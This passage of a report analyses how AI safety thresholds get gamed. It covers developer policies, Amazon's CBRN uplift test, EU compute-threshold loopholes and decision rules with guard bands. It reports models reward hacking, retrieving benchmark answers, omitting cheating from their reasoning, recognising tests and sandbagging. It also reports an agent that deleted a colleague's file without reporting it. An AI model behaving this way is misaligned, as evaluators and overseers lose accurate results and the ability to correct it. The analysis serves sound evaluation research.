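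The idea of an exception for competition is older than version 3.0. Painter describes an escape clause in the original proposal for such policies, meant for when the world is already in great danger and one company's pause would make matters worse. That company could continue, but the clause would be much harder to use than one without conditions, because the company would have to notify the authorities, call for government intervention and tell the public that the danger was no longer hypothetical.

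Suppose three companies would each pause at a certain capability level unless a rival had already released a comparable model. Once a fourth company with no such policy releases one, none of the three has to pause, so the most lenient company sets the limit for all. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar concern about frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, under which standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

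A company can also pause when no rule requires it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Earlier that month Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). This is weaker evidence, because the article is an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, reviewed by an editor. The November pause shows that Anthropic was still willing to stop after dropping the commitment, but because the pause is voluntary, the company can end it when it chooses.

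Under California's SB-53, a large developer must publish its own framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. For a company with billions in revenue, a fine of that size is probably less than the cost of delaying a release. The law may also encourage vague frameworks, because a framework with few firm commitments is harder to violate.

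### Amazon's test with criteria set in advance

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can limit its own discretion. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and *uplift* is the extra help a model gives beyond public tools. Amazon's researchers and an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, set criteria for material uplift and then tested one of Amazon's unreleased models against them.

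The study's 527 participants had some basic scientific training but no expertise, though the nuclear part required no training. They wrote attack plans for invented scenarios, and nobody carried out any part of a plan. One group planned with only an internet search engine. Another had the model from the start. A third planned without the model on one day and revised the same plans with it on another. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones had been written or revised with the model.

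Gupta and colleagues tested for two kinds of uplift. *Generative* uplift means that people who start with the model write better plans than people without it. *Revisionist* uplift means that people improve their existing plans once they get the model. To count as material uplift, the improvement on at least one measure had to pass two tests in both comparisons:

- it was statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of measures compared;
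- it was at least 10% of the measure's range.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each would have to reach 0.25%. Without a correction, 20 independent comparisons would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

The study also had secondary criteria. One asked whether experts rated at least 10% of the model-assisted work as expert-level. Another compared the experts' estimates of how likely a plan was to succeed with the share of known real plots that had succeeded. The table gives the results, with the cut-offs for success in brackets:

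| Type of weapon | Material uplift | Expert-level ratings | Chance of delivering the weapon | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | no | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | no | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | no | 26% | 8% (17%) | not scored |

Only the radiological domain met the main criterion. Before release, Amazon trained the model further on the problems it had found, updated its content filters and retested. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Amazon also published the finding that its model had initially exceeded a threshold.

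Even with criteria this detailed, some verdicts depend on debatable choices. For the radiological plans, the rule required both generative and revisionist uplift to be significant. The paper's text describes only the generative uplift as significant, but the published table marks the main criterion as met. Readers can't tell whether the revisionist comparison also passed or whether Amazon leaned towards caution.

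The cut-offs for success also vary greatly between weapons, because few known radiological plots had succeeded (3 of 42 led to a release) while many chemical ones had (214 of 387). If Amazon had applied the radiological cut-offs of 7% and 2% to every weapon, the chemical and biological plans would have met them too. The main verdict on material uplift would not have changed, because it depends on the comparison between groups.

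The rule that an improvement must cover 10% of the range could hide serious changes. A model that raised the chance of mass casualties from 2% to 11% would make them more than five times as likely but still fall one percentage point short. Requiring both kinds of uplift also makes it easier for a model to stay under the threshold. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time.

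The participants who revised their plans had both the model and a second day, and no group had a second day without the model. Some of their improvement may therefore have come from the extra time rather than the model.

A company that sets its criteria in advance can't choose the rule after seeing the data, but it can still choose a lenient one. Amazon published its cut-offs, so outsiders can calculate how much they affect the result.

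### Legal thresholds for computing power

A company can't rewrite a legal threshold, but it may be able to change its model to stay under it. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it against theft.

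A common approximation for training a language model is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the 10^25 threshold. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the threshold. The second model would probably be slightly weaker, but not by enough to make it safe if the first is dangerous.

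In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) defend computing power as the best measure available before release. A developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it tends to rise with capability and cost. But they warn that its link with capability has weakened, partly because newer models improve their answers by using more computing power after training. They recommend updating the threshold regularly and using it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so staying under it doesn't guarantee an exemption.

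Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much training compute a developer could save without losing capability:

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with the help of an existing one | up to about 10 times |
| Enlarging an existing model instead of starting again | 20–76% |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to answer each question | about 100 times |

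They caution that the experiments behind these figures were not designed to measure savings. If the first estimate holds, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could match one that would otherwise need 2 × 10^25, although only the second exceeds the threshold. Whether the new model crosses the threshold can then depend on how much of the existing model's compute counts towards the total. Erben and colleagues recommend counting everything that directly contributes to the new model unless there is a clear reason to exclude it.

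A separate threshold applies to companies that modify another company's model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that such a company takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos found that further training made a statistically significant difference of about 2% to general performance once it reached 14.4% of the original compute. In advice meant for the United States, they suggested counting further training from 15%. On narrow tasks such as mathematics, less than 10% could make a large difference. A company could therefore make a model considerably better at one dangerous task and stay well below the Commission's threshold.

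A chain of modifications might also escape the rule. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, the total compute more than doubles, but none of them exceeds the threshold unless the authorities add the steps together.

The EU's Code of Practice, which offers developers a recognised way to comply with the AI Act, relies on thresholds that developers set themselves. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a company that signs must define measurable risk tiers, based on model capabilities, before it needs them. It then compares each model with the tiers and releases it only if every serious risk is acceptable.

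Defining the tiers in advance makes it harder for a company to relax its standards just before a release. But under the EU's Code of Practice, the company still decides how much risk is acceptable, and it has to publish only summaries of its framework and reports, and only in limited circumstances. The EU's AI Office can see more than the public, so someone outside the company can read commitments that the company could otherwise interpret alone. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

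### Demonstrated and possible avoidance

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, list ways companies could follow the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. A developer could report only benchmarks that make its model look unremarkable, train a model to underperform on tests (a form of sandbagging), or spread training over many devices so that the total computing power is hard to add up. These are hypotheses, because Yew and colleagues found little documentation of such conduct under the Act, which was still new. They rely mainly on examples from other fields. Chrysler, for instance, designed a car so that American regulators would class it as a light truck, which faced looser environmental rules.

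The financial motive is also uncertain. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems or models, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Developers may care more about avoiding outside scrutiny and delayed releases than about avoiding paperwork. Developers of the largest models would have to cut their training compute by a large factor to get below 10^25 FLOP, so the temptation to stay under the threshold is probably greatest for companies already near it.

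For both company and legal thresholds, what developers have done is easier to establish than why they did it:

| Conduct | Known facts | Evidence that would show avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some tests lacked basic techniques | testers knew of a stronger method and left it out to get a lower score |
| Weakening a promise | Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026 and cited competition | a particular model was about to trigger the pause |
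| Saving training compute | developers often train small models with the help of larger ones | internal plans give the legal threshold as the reason |
| Selective reporting under the AI Act | Yew and colleagues describe how it could work | the developer withheld results that pointed to high-impact capabilities |

Anthropic's change is the clearest documented case of a developer loosening a constraint on itself, and Anthropic made it openly. The evidence on computing power is harder to interpret. A model trained with the help of a larger one also costs less to run, so a developer would often choose that method even if the AI Act did not exist. Internal documents would settle the matter sooner than a bunching test, and regulators can demand them more easily than researchers can.

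## When the model under test responds to the evaluation

Even if a developer chooses a fair threshold and works hard on elicitation, the model can distort the score by reward hacking, which many evaluators call cheating, or by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). It may also show *evaluation awareness*, meaning that it recognises that it is being tested.

| Behaviour | Effect on a safety benchmark | Effect on a dangerous-capability test |
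|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | can lower the violation rate, so an unsafe model passes | raises the score, so a weaker model seems to cross the threshold |
| Evaluation awareness | lowers the violation rate if the model behaves better in tests than in real use | can lead to cheating or to sandbagging, so the score may go either way |
| Sandbagging | seldom relevant, since doing badly means more violations | lowers the score, so a dangerous model stays under the threshold |

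Evaluation awareness can change a score only if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Such a change in behaviour is one way the adversarial form of Goodhart's law can arise.

### Cheating that raises the score

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them, so they hadn't misunderstood the task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, add that the behaviour appears in leading models without overfitting, so a developer can get an inflated score on a benchmark it never trained on.

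The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters without breaking stated rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than others. AISI used a language model to read the full record of each run and flag violations. Because this monitor can miss some violations, AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

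An evaluator can't correct the score just by asking the model what it did. The models in AISI's tests described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules. They also often left the cheating out of their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people review the records before it publishes a capability result, which takes time that a fast release schedule may not allow.

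When a score is near a threshold, a few undeserved passes can change the verdict. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, examined runs on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. It found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task by using a solution from the internet, and one in which the older o3 had done so. If a model attempts each task once, each such case adds 2.5 percentage points to its score.

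The share is far larger on some tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. It also describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, used another model to audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions were retrieved rather than worked out. If a model with that share of retrieved solutions passed 60% of the tasks, it would have worked out answers to only about 22% of them. Its pass rate without retrieval could be anywhere from 22% to 60%, because nobody knows how many of the tasks it passed by retrieval it could have solved honestly.

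### One model with three time horizons

METR encountered this problem when it measured the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR runs a model on software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve of success against length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

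Suppose a model makes ten attempts at four-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly six times, cheats once and fails three times. In ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly twice, cheats five times and fails three times. The time horizon below comes from a straight line between the two success rates, with task length on a logarithmic scale.

| Treatment of cheating | Success on 4-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
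|---|---|---|---|
| counts as failure | 60% | 20% | 5.7 hours |
| runs discarded | 67% | 40% | 9.5 hours |
| counts as success | 70% | 70% | more than 16 hours |

The estimates differ so much because the cheating is concentrated on the long tasks, which determine where the curve falls to 50%. In the last row the curve never falls to 50% within the range of the test, so the estimate depends on extrapolation.

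METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same testing software. The table compares METR's three estimates with a hypothetical capability threshold of 40 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | below |
| runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | above |
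| counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable | above |

The model and its runs are the same in every row, so the verdict depends only on how the evaluator counts cheating. A developer that wants to avoid stronger safeguards would prefer to count cheating as failure, while one that wants to advertise its model's programming skill would prefer to count it as success. METR counts it as failure by default, and settled on that method before testing this model.

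None of the treatments is clearly right. Counting every cheating run as a failure gives the lowest plausible estimate and counting every one as a success gives the highest, since an honest attempt could have gone either way. Discarding the runs is a fair compromise only if they resemble the runs that remain, and in this case it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

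The confidence intervals also leave room for argument. GPT-5.6 Sol would be right at the threshold for a company that classifies models as a precaution, even under the strictest treatment, whose interval ends at 40 hours. If the company instead required strong evidence of a crossing, the 71-hour estimate wouldn't be enough, because its interval starts at 13 hours.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

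METR notes that the wording of the task instructions can change how often a model cheats. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* quotes a researcher who says an instruction as simple as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. Two evaluators who word their instructions differently could therefore get different time horizons for the same model, even if they use the same tasks and count cheating the same way.

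### Cheating rates from 25 scenarios

An evaluator can also measure cheating as a separate property. Gray Swan, the company behind the Frontier Hazard Tracker, runs AI agents through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. Its page gives the rates for the newest OpenAI and Google models, including the lowest, 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, gives the rates for the Claude models and the two highest rates in the table.

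| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The scenarios cover ordinary work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one where the agent has to free space in a shared file store. An agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Faisal also reports that the 25 scenarios span 11 environments and each variant is repeated five times.

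With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and each would account for 0.8 percentage points. The published 1.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%, so some scenarios probably have several variants. But repeating a scenario gives little evidence of how a model would behave in a different one, so the effective sample size is closer to 25 than to the number of runs.

Suppose, as the extreme case, that a model either always or never cheats in a given scenario. The standard error for Gemini 3.8 Flash is then

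√(0.628 × 0.372 ÷ 25) = 0.097

or 9.7 percentage points, and its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 82%. That is still far above the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the scenarios are ample evidence that the two models behave very differently in tests of this kind. The gap of 12 points between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 could be chance, although a comparison scenario by scenario would be more precise. The gap of 0.3 points between the two OpenAI models may come from only one or two runs. If a buyer required a rate of at most 1%, GPT-6.2 Astra would qualify and GPT-6.2 Sol would not.

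A low rate on 25 scenarios also can't rule out problems in other situations. If a model always cheated in 11% of the situations it might meet, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

Gray Swan's launch announcement (2026) shows how fragile a ranking can be. It lists five models from Anthropic and OpenAI as having the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%, but Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% falls within that range.

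In October 2026, the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench found that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and the next-best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 39%, according to IT Brew. Any OpenAI model in that comparison must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time, whereas Gray Swan gives OpenAI the lowest rates of all. The two tests used different tasks and may have used different model versions. Both found a low cheating rate for Claude Opus 5.5 and a high one for Grok, and that agreement is better evidence than either test's percentages.

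Gray Swan also has ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among Gray Swan's clients and reports that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

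If the measured rate of cheating falls from one model to the next, the models may have become more honest or the evaluator may have become worse at catching them. A model that cheats in 10% of runs has an observed rate of 9% if the evaluator catches nine cases in ten, and 3% if it catches three in ten. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch more serious problems too. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since training might have taught that model to escape notice. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% may be accurate, but the rate alone can't show whether the model cheats less or is caught less often.

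### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness distorts a safety score if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Let *a* be the share of test prompts that the model recognises, *v* its violation rate on those prompts and *u* its rate on the rest. Then

measured rate = *av* + (1 − *a*)*u*

If the model seldom mistakes real users for testers, its rate in real use is close to *u*.

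OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. If a chatbot's violation rate were 3.5% when it didn't recognise a test and 1% when it did, the same rise in awareness would lower its measured rate from 3.45% to just under 3%. The chatbot would then meet a 3% limit without having become any safer for its users.

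The rise in awareness comes from a real experiment, but the violation rates are invented, and the effect on the score depends on the difference between those rates. A model that recognises every test but behaves the same anyway gets an accurate score. A single training run also can't show how quickly awareness grows in other runs.

MIRI recounts a later finding by Anthropic, from March 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answers online. In runs of BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic documented two successful attempts to recover the answers and sixteen failed ones. METR also saw substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding gives a rate that can be compared with the 20.6%.

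Evaluators often measure awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This method misses models that recognise a test but don't mention it. AISI found that models often leave cheating out of their reasoning, which suggests that the method could miss many cases. OpenAI also concluded from its tests of GPT-6 Astra that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

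### Deliberate underperformance

Early experiments on sandbagging tested whether models could do it at all. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. The models' scores on those questions fell, while their scores on general questions held up. The researchers also trained models to hide the knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. Because the researchers had asked for the underperformance, these experiments did not show whether models were inclined to sandbag on their own.

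The further a model's true ability is above a threshold, the more it has to sandbag to stay under it. If a model can solve a share *p* of the tasks and deliberately fails a share *s* of those, its score is *p*(1 − *s*). With a threshold of 50%, a model that can solve 60% of the tasks has to fail just over one in six of those it could solve, while a model that can solve 90% has to fail more than four in nine. Sandbagging is therefore probably hardest to notice in models that have only just become dangerous, which are the models a threshold should catch.

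Crude sandbagging can be detectable because it can push a score well below chance. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 15 or fewer correct answers only about 1% of the time, so a score of 10 suggests that the model knows many of the answers and avoids them. This check would miss a model that deliberately scored 45, since that is above the 25 expected from guessing.

Later work on detection has had mixed results. In 2025 the UK institute staged a contest in which one team trained some models to underperform and another tried, without reliable success, to tell them from models that were simply weaker. Training the underperforming models on even one correct demonstration restored their full ability, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a jump in score wasn't proof that a model had been holding back.

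If a model scores 42% at first and 55% after such training, it can do what a 50% capability threshold describes, whether it was sandbagging before or its testers had elicited it badly. The evaluator can therefore use the higher score without knowing the reason for the lower one. The reason matters more when the evaluator has to decide whether to trust the model's other results.

### Reactions to a particular threshold

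Responding to a test is different from responding to a threshold on its scale. A model that cheats tries to raise its score however high it already is, while a model that targets a threshold would keep its score just below it.

Apollo Research came close to testing this in 2024. It gave models an arithmetic test along with a document stating that a score above 50% would lead the developer to remove the skill. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then did worse than when a high score had no such consequence. Van der Weij and colleagues found that models could aim for a particular score when told to. In both experiments, however, the researchers gave the model the target.

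A model would have to learn a company's real threshold some other way, from its training data or a web search. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was taking, so a model might also find out what depends on the result. But Opus 4.6 was looking for answers that would raise its score, and neither Apollo's experiment nor Anthropic's finding shows a model deliberately underperforming to stay under a company's published threshold. Many of these thresholds would also be hard to aim for, because the company publishes a sentence about dangerous capability and keeps private the score that serves as a warning.

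An evaluator could test for the effect directly by telling the model in a random half of the runs that safeguards start at a score of 50%, and in the other half that they start at 70%. If the model ignores the threshold, its average score should be about the same in both halves. If it aims to stay just under the threshold, its average score should be higher in the 70% runs, provided it can reach 70%.

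## Decision rules that make a threshold harder to game

Developers, testers and perhaps models respond to the *decision rule*, which turns a score into a decision. An evaluator can change this rule without changing the prompts. Laboratories that check grocery scales or blood samples have long needed decision rules because they also have to pass or fail what they measure despite measurement error. The 1,000-prompt example has so far used the simplest rule, under which 30 violations earn a Good and 31 do not, however uncertain the count. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from UKAS, the body that accredits British laboratories, has an appendix on the problem with rules that ignore measurement uncertainty.

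### Guard bands

The usual remedy is to use two limits instead of one. The *tolerance limit* (TL) is the point where quality stops being acceptable, and the *acceptance limit* (AL) is the worst result the evaluator will pass. The guard band is the gap between them. *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024) defines its width as

w = |TL − AL|

If 3% is the highest tolerable violation rate and the evaluator only passes a model with at most 20 violations in 1,000, the guard band is 10 violations wide, or one percentage point.

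The standard reference on the subject is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), also published as ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012). It describes how to choose acceptance limits that balance two risks. *Consumer's risk* is the risk of accepting an item that is outside the tolerance limit, and *producer's risk* is the risk of rejecting one that is inside it.

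The table shows both risks for the chatbot test, again assuming independent prompts and perfect labelling. The last column is for a test with 12,000 prompts and its own guard band.

| True violation rate | Limit 30, one attempt | Limit 30, best of five | Limit 20, one attempt | Limit 20, best of five | Limit 329 of 12,000, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.7% | above 99.9% | 55.9% | 98.3% | above 99.9% |
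| 2.5% | 86.6% | above 99.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% | 95.6% |
| 3% | 54.8% | 98.1% | 3.3% | 15.6% | 5.0% |
| 3.5% | 22.2% | 71.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% | below 0.1% |

Lowering the limit from 30 to 20 cuts the best-of-five pass rate of the 3.5% system from 71.6% to 1.9%. But a system with a true rate of 2%, well inside the tolerance limit, now fails its first attempt 44% of the time, and a system at 2.5% fails 82% of the time.

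The guard band makes retakes much less harmful. With a limit of 20 and five attempts, the 2% system passes about as often as it did with a limit of 30 and one attempt, while the 3.5% system passes less than a tenth as often. In the earlier market, where half the chatbots had a true rate of 2.5% and half 3.5%, 42% of those that passed within five attempts were over the limit, compared with 2.9% when the guard band is used.

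Five attempts also use 5,000 prompts, and the evaluator could learn more by using them all in a single test. With an acceptance limit of 129 violations in 5,000, the 2% system would almost always pass, the 3.5% system almost never would, and a system at exactly 3% would pass less than 5% of the time.

A larger test allows a narrower guard band, so fewer systems that meet the threshold fail. With 12,000 prompts, an acceptance limit of 329 violations (2.74%) protects buyers about as well as a limit of 2% does with 1,000, and the system at 2.5% now passes 96% of the time. A system at 2.9% still fails about 84% of the time. No affordable test can protect buyers from systems just over the threshold without failing most of those just under it.

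### Confidence bounds and the burden of proof

A limit of 20 violations is the highest that keeps the risk of accepting a system with a true rate of exactly 3% at 5% or less. The count for such a system has a standard deviation of 5.4 violations. A one-sided 95% margin is 1.645 times that, or 8.9, which would put the limit at about 21. The exact binomial figures are slightly stricter. The system gets 21 or fewer violations 5.2% of the time, and 20 or fewer 3.3% of the time.

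The evaluator can state the same rule as a confidence bound: a system passes only if the upper 95% bound on its true rate is below 3%. After 20 violations in 1,000, the bound is about 2.9%, and after 21 it is just over 3%. This version works for a test of any length and puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the evaluator instead had to prove that a system was over 3% before failing it, the limits would be far looser:

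| Prompts in the test | Violations allowed if the developer must prove safety | Violations allowed if the evaluator must prove danger |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 39 |
| 3,000 | 74 | 106 |
| 12,000 | 329 | 391 |

Whether a measured rate of 5% passes a 200-prompt test depends on who carries the burden of proof. A developer with an unsafe system benefits from a short, noisy test if the evaluator carries the burden, while putting it on the developer gives those with safe systems a reason to pay for a long test. A system with a true rate of 2% would then pass the 200-prompt test only 9% of the time, so its developer would probably need a longer one, an expense that falls hardest on small developers.

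UKAS also gives examples of a rule that passes an item when the probability of false acceptance is no higher than an agreed maximum. To calculate that probability for a chatbot, the evaluator needs some idea of the true violation rates of chatbots on the market. In the market split evenly between true rates of 2.5% and 3.5%, a chatbot that measures exactly 3% has a 52% chance of having a true rate over the limit. To keep this chance at 5% or less, the evaluator must pass only chatbots with 21 violations or fewer. If nine chatbots in ten had a true rate of 2.5%, the evaluator could allow up to 27. This rule fails fewer safe systems when most developers are careful, but it also makes an unsafe newcomer more likely to pass because other developers' chatbots are safe, and the evaluator has to notice when the market changes.

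UKAS lists another option, "constrained" simple acceptance, which keeps the acceptance limit at the tolerance limit but caps the measurement uncertainty. An evaluator could keep the limit at 3% and require at least 12,000 prompts. The system at 3.5% would then pass within five attempts less than 1% of the time, although a system at exactly 3% would still pass a single attempt about half the time.

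### Does a published guard band only move the line?

A developer who knows that the acceptance limit is 20 will aim for 20 instead of 30. The guard band lowers the cut-off by 10 violations, but a small improvement is still most valuable at the cut-off. Evidence from the European bank supports this objection, since the loan officers' extra trials moved with the cut-off when the bank made it stricter.

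The objection is correct about where developers will direct their effort, but it overlooks what happens to the systems that pass. If gaming can take at most *g* off the measured rate, then apart from luck

highest true rate that can pass = acceptance limit + *g*

With an acceptance limit of 3% and a *g* of half a point, systems at up to 3.5% can pass. Lowering the limit to 2% means only systems at up to 2.5% can pass, which leaves half a point to cover random error. A guard band can therefore absorb a limited amount of gaming as well as random error, if the evaluator makes it wide enough for both.

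The developer in the earlier example, with a true rate of 3.4%, reached 3% by gaming alone, but to reach 2% it has to take off 1.4 points. It will game the first half point, the most it can, for $50,000, and pay $270,000 for real improvement on the remaining 0.9 points, which brings its true rate down to 2.5%. If the contract is worth less than the total of $320,000, the developer will give up, which is a loss to everyone if the system could have been made safe more cheaply in a way the test doesn't recognise.

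The objection is fully right when there is no practical bound on gaming. If a filter that recognises the benchmark's style lowers a system's measured rate from 3.5% to 1.5%, the system has a 92% chance of meeting a limit of 20. The guard band then burdens only the developers who don't use such a filter. It can also make matters worse, as in the earlier example of rare tricks, because few of the systems that pass a very strict limit are ones that weren't gamed.

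Evaluators can also add too many margins. The testing company Kiwa makes an exception to its decision rule when a standard's limit already includes a guard band. A regulator might set a cautious limit of 3%, a benchmark organisation might lower it to 2%, and a buyer might then insist on 1%, each thinking it is adding the only margin.

### Publishing the score and spreading the consequences

An evaluator can keep the threshold where it is but make less depend on it. The simplest way is to print the score and its margin of error beside the grade. A buyer who reads "Good, 2.9% (2.6% to 3.2%)" next to "Fair, 3.1% (2.8% to 3.4%)" can see that the two systems are nearly indistinguishable, and will probably not pay much more for the first. But if the buyer's own rules permit only systems rated Good, a small difference in score at the threshold still determines which system the buyer can choose.

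Publishing the score also has drawbacks. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument about voluntary certificates implies that some mediocre developers will decline to be evaluated if the score would reveal that they are mediocre. Others may compete over score differences smaller than the margin of error. If the evaluator's labels are as unreliable as those in the MLCommons jailbreak test, the margin of error must include labelling error as well as sampling error, or the score will look more reliable than it is.

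Kiwa's compromise is to accept a result that meets the limit but is in doubt because of measurement uncertainty, and to mark it "Accepted*" instead of "Accepted". A safety benchmark could do the same for every system that passes with 21 to 30 violations. This would create another threshold at 20, though less would probably depend on it.

Graduated consequences go further, because they reduce the jump itself. Suppose a capability test has 100 tasks and a standard error of 5 percentage points, and safeguards costing $10 million become compulsory when a model solves half the tasks. By the earlier formula for the gain per point, a developer at the threshold saves an expected $800,000 for each point it takes off its model's score. If the required spending on safeguards instead rises steadily from zero at 30% to $10 million at 70%, the notch is replaced by two kinks, at 30% and 70%, and the expected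 saving is about $250,000 per point across most of that range.

The total incentive hasn't changed. A developer whose model scores 40% used to gain about $110,000 from one more point and now gains more than twice that. Graduation reduces the pressure where it was strongest and spreads the rest over more developers, which helps if each further point is harder to game than the last.

Real safeguards come in steps, but measurement error smooths them out. With four steps of $2.5 million each, at 35%, 45%, 55% and 65%, the value of a point between the two middle steps varies only from about $246,000 to $254,000. If the evaluator cuts the standard error to 1 point, the value of a point has a separate peak of nearly $1 million at each step.

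Several companies already have steps of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that some frameworks have tiered thresholds that trigger safeguards well before the risk becomes intolerable. Microsoft, for example, rates cyber capability as low, medium, high or critical. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) introduced *Tracked Capability Levels* below some of its existing *Critical Capability Levels*. A model reaches the lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when the help it gives could lead to significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing the model. At the critical level, it must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The framework has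 no lower level for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation.

Some safeguards work badly when only partly applied. A thief only needs to copy a model once, so security that stops nine attempts in ten may provide much less than nine-tenths of the protection. More steps also mean more borderline cases to dispute. Manipulation is also harder for outsiders to detect at a kink than at a notch.

### Separate limits for entering and leaving a band

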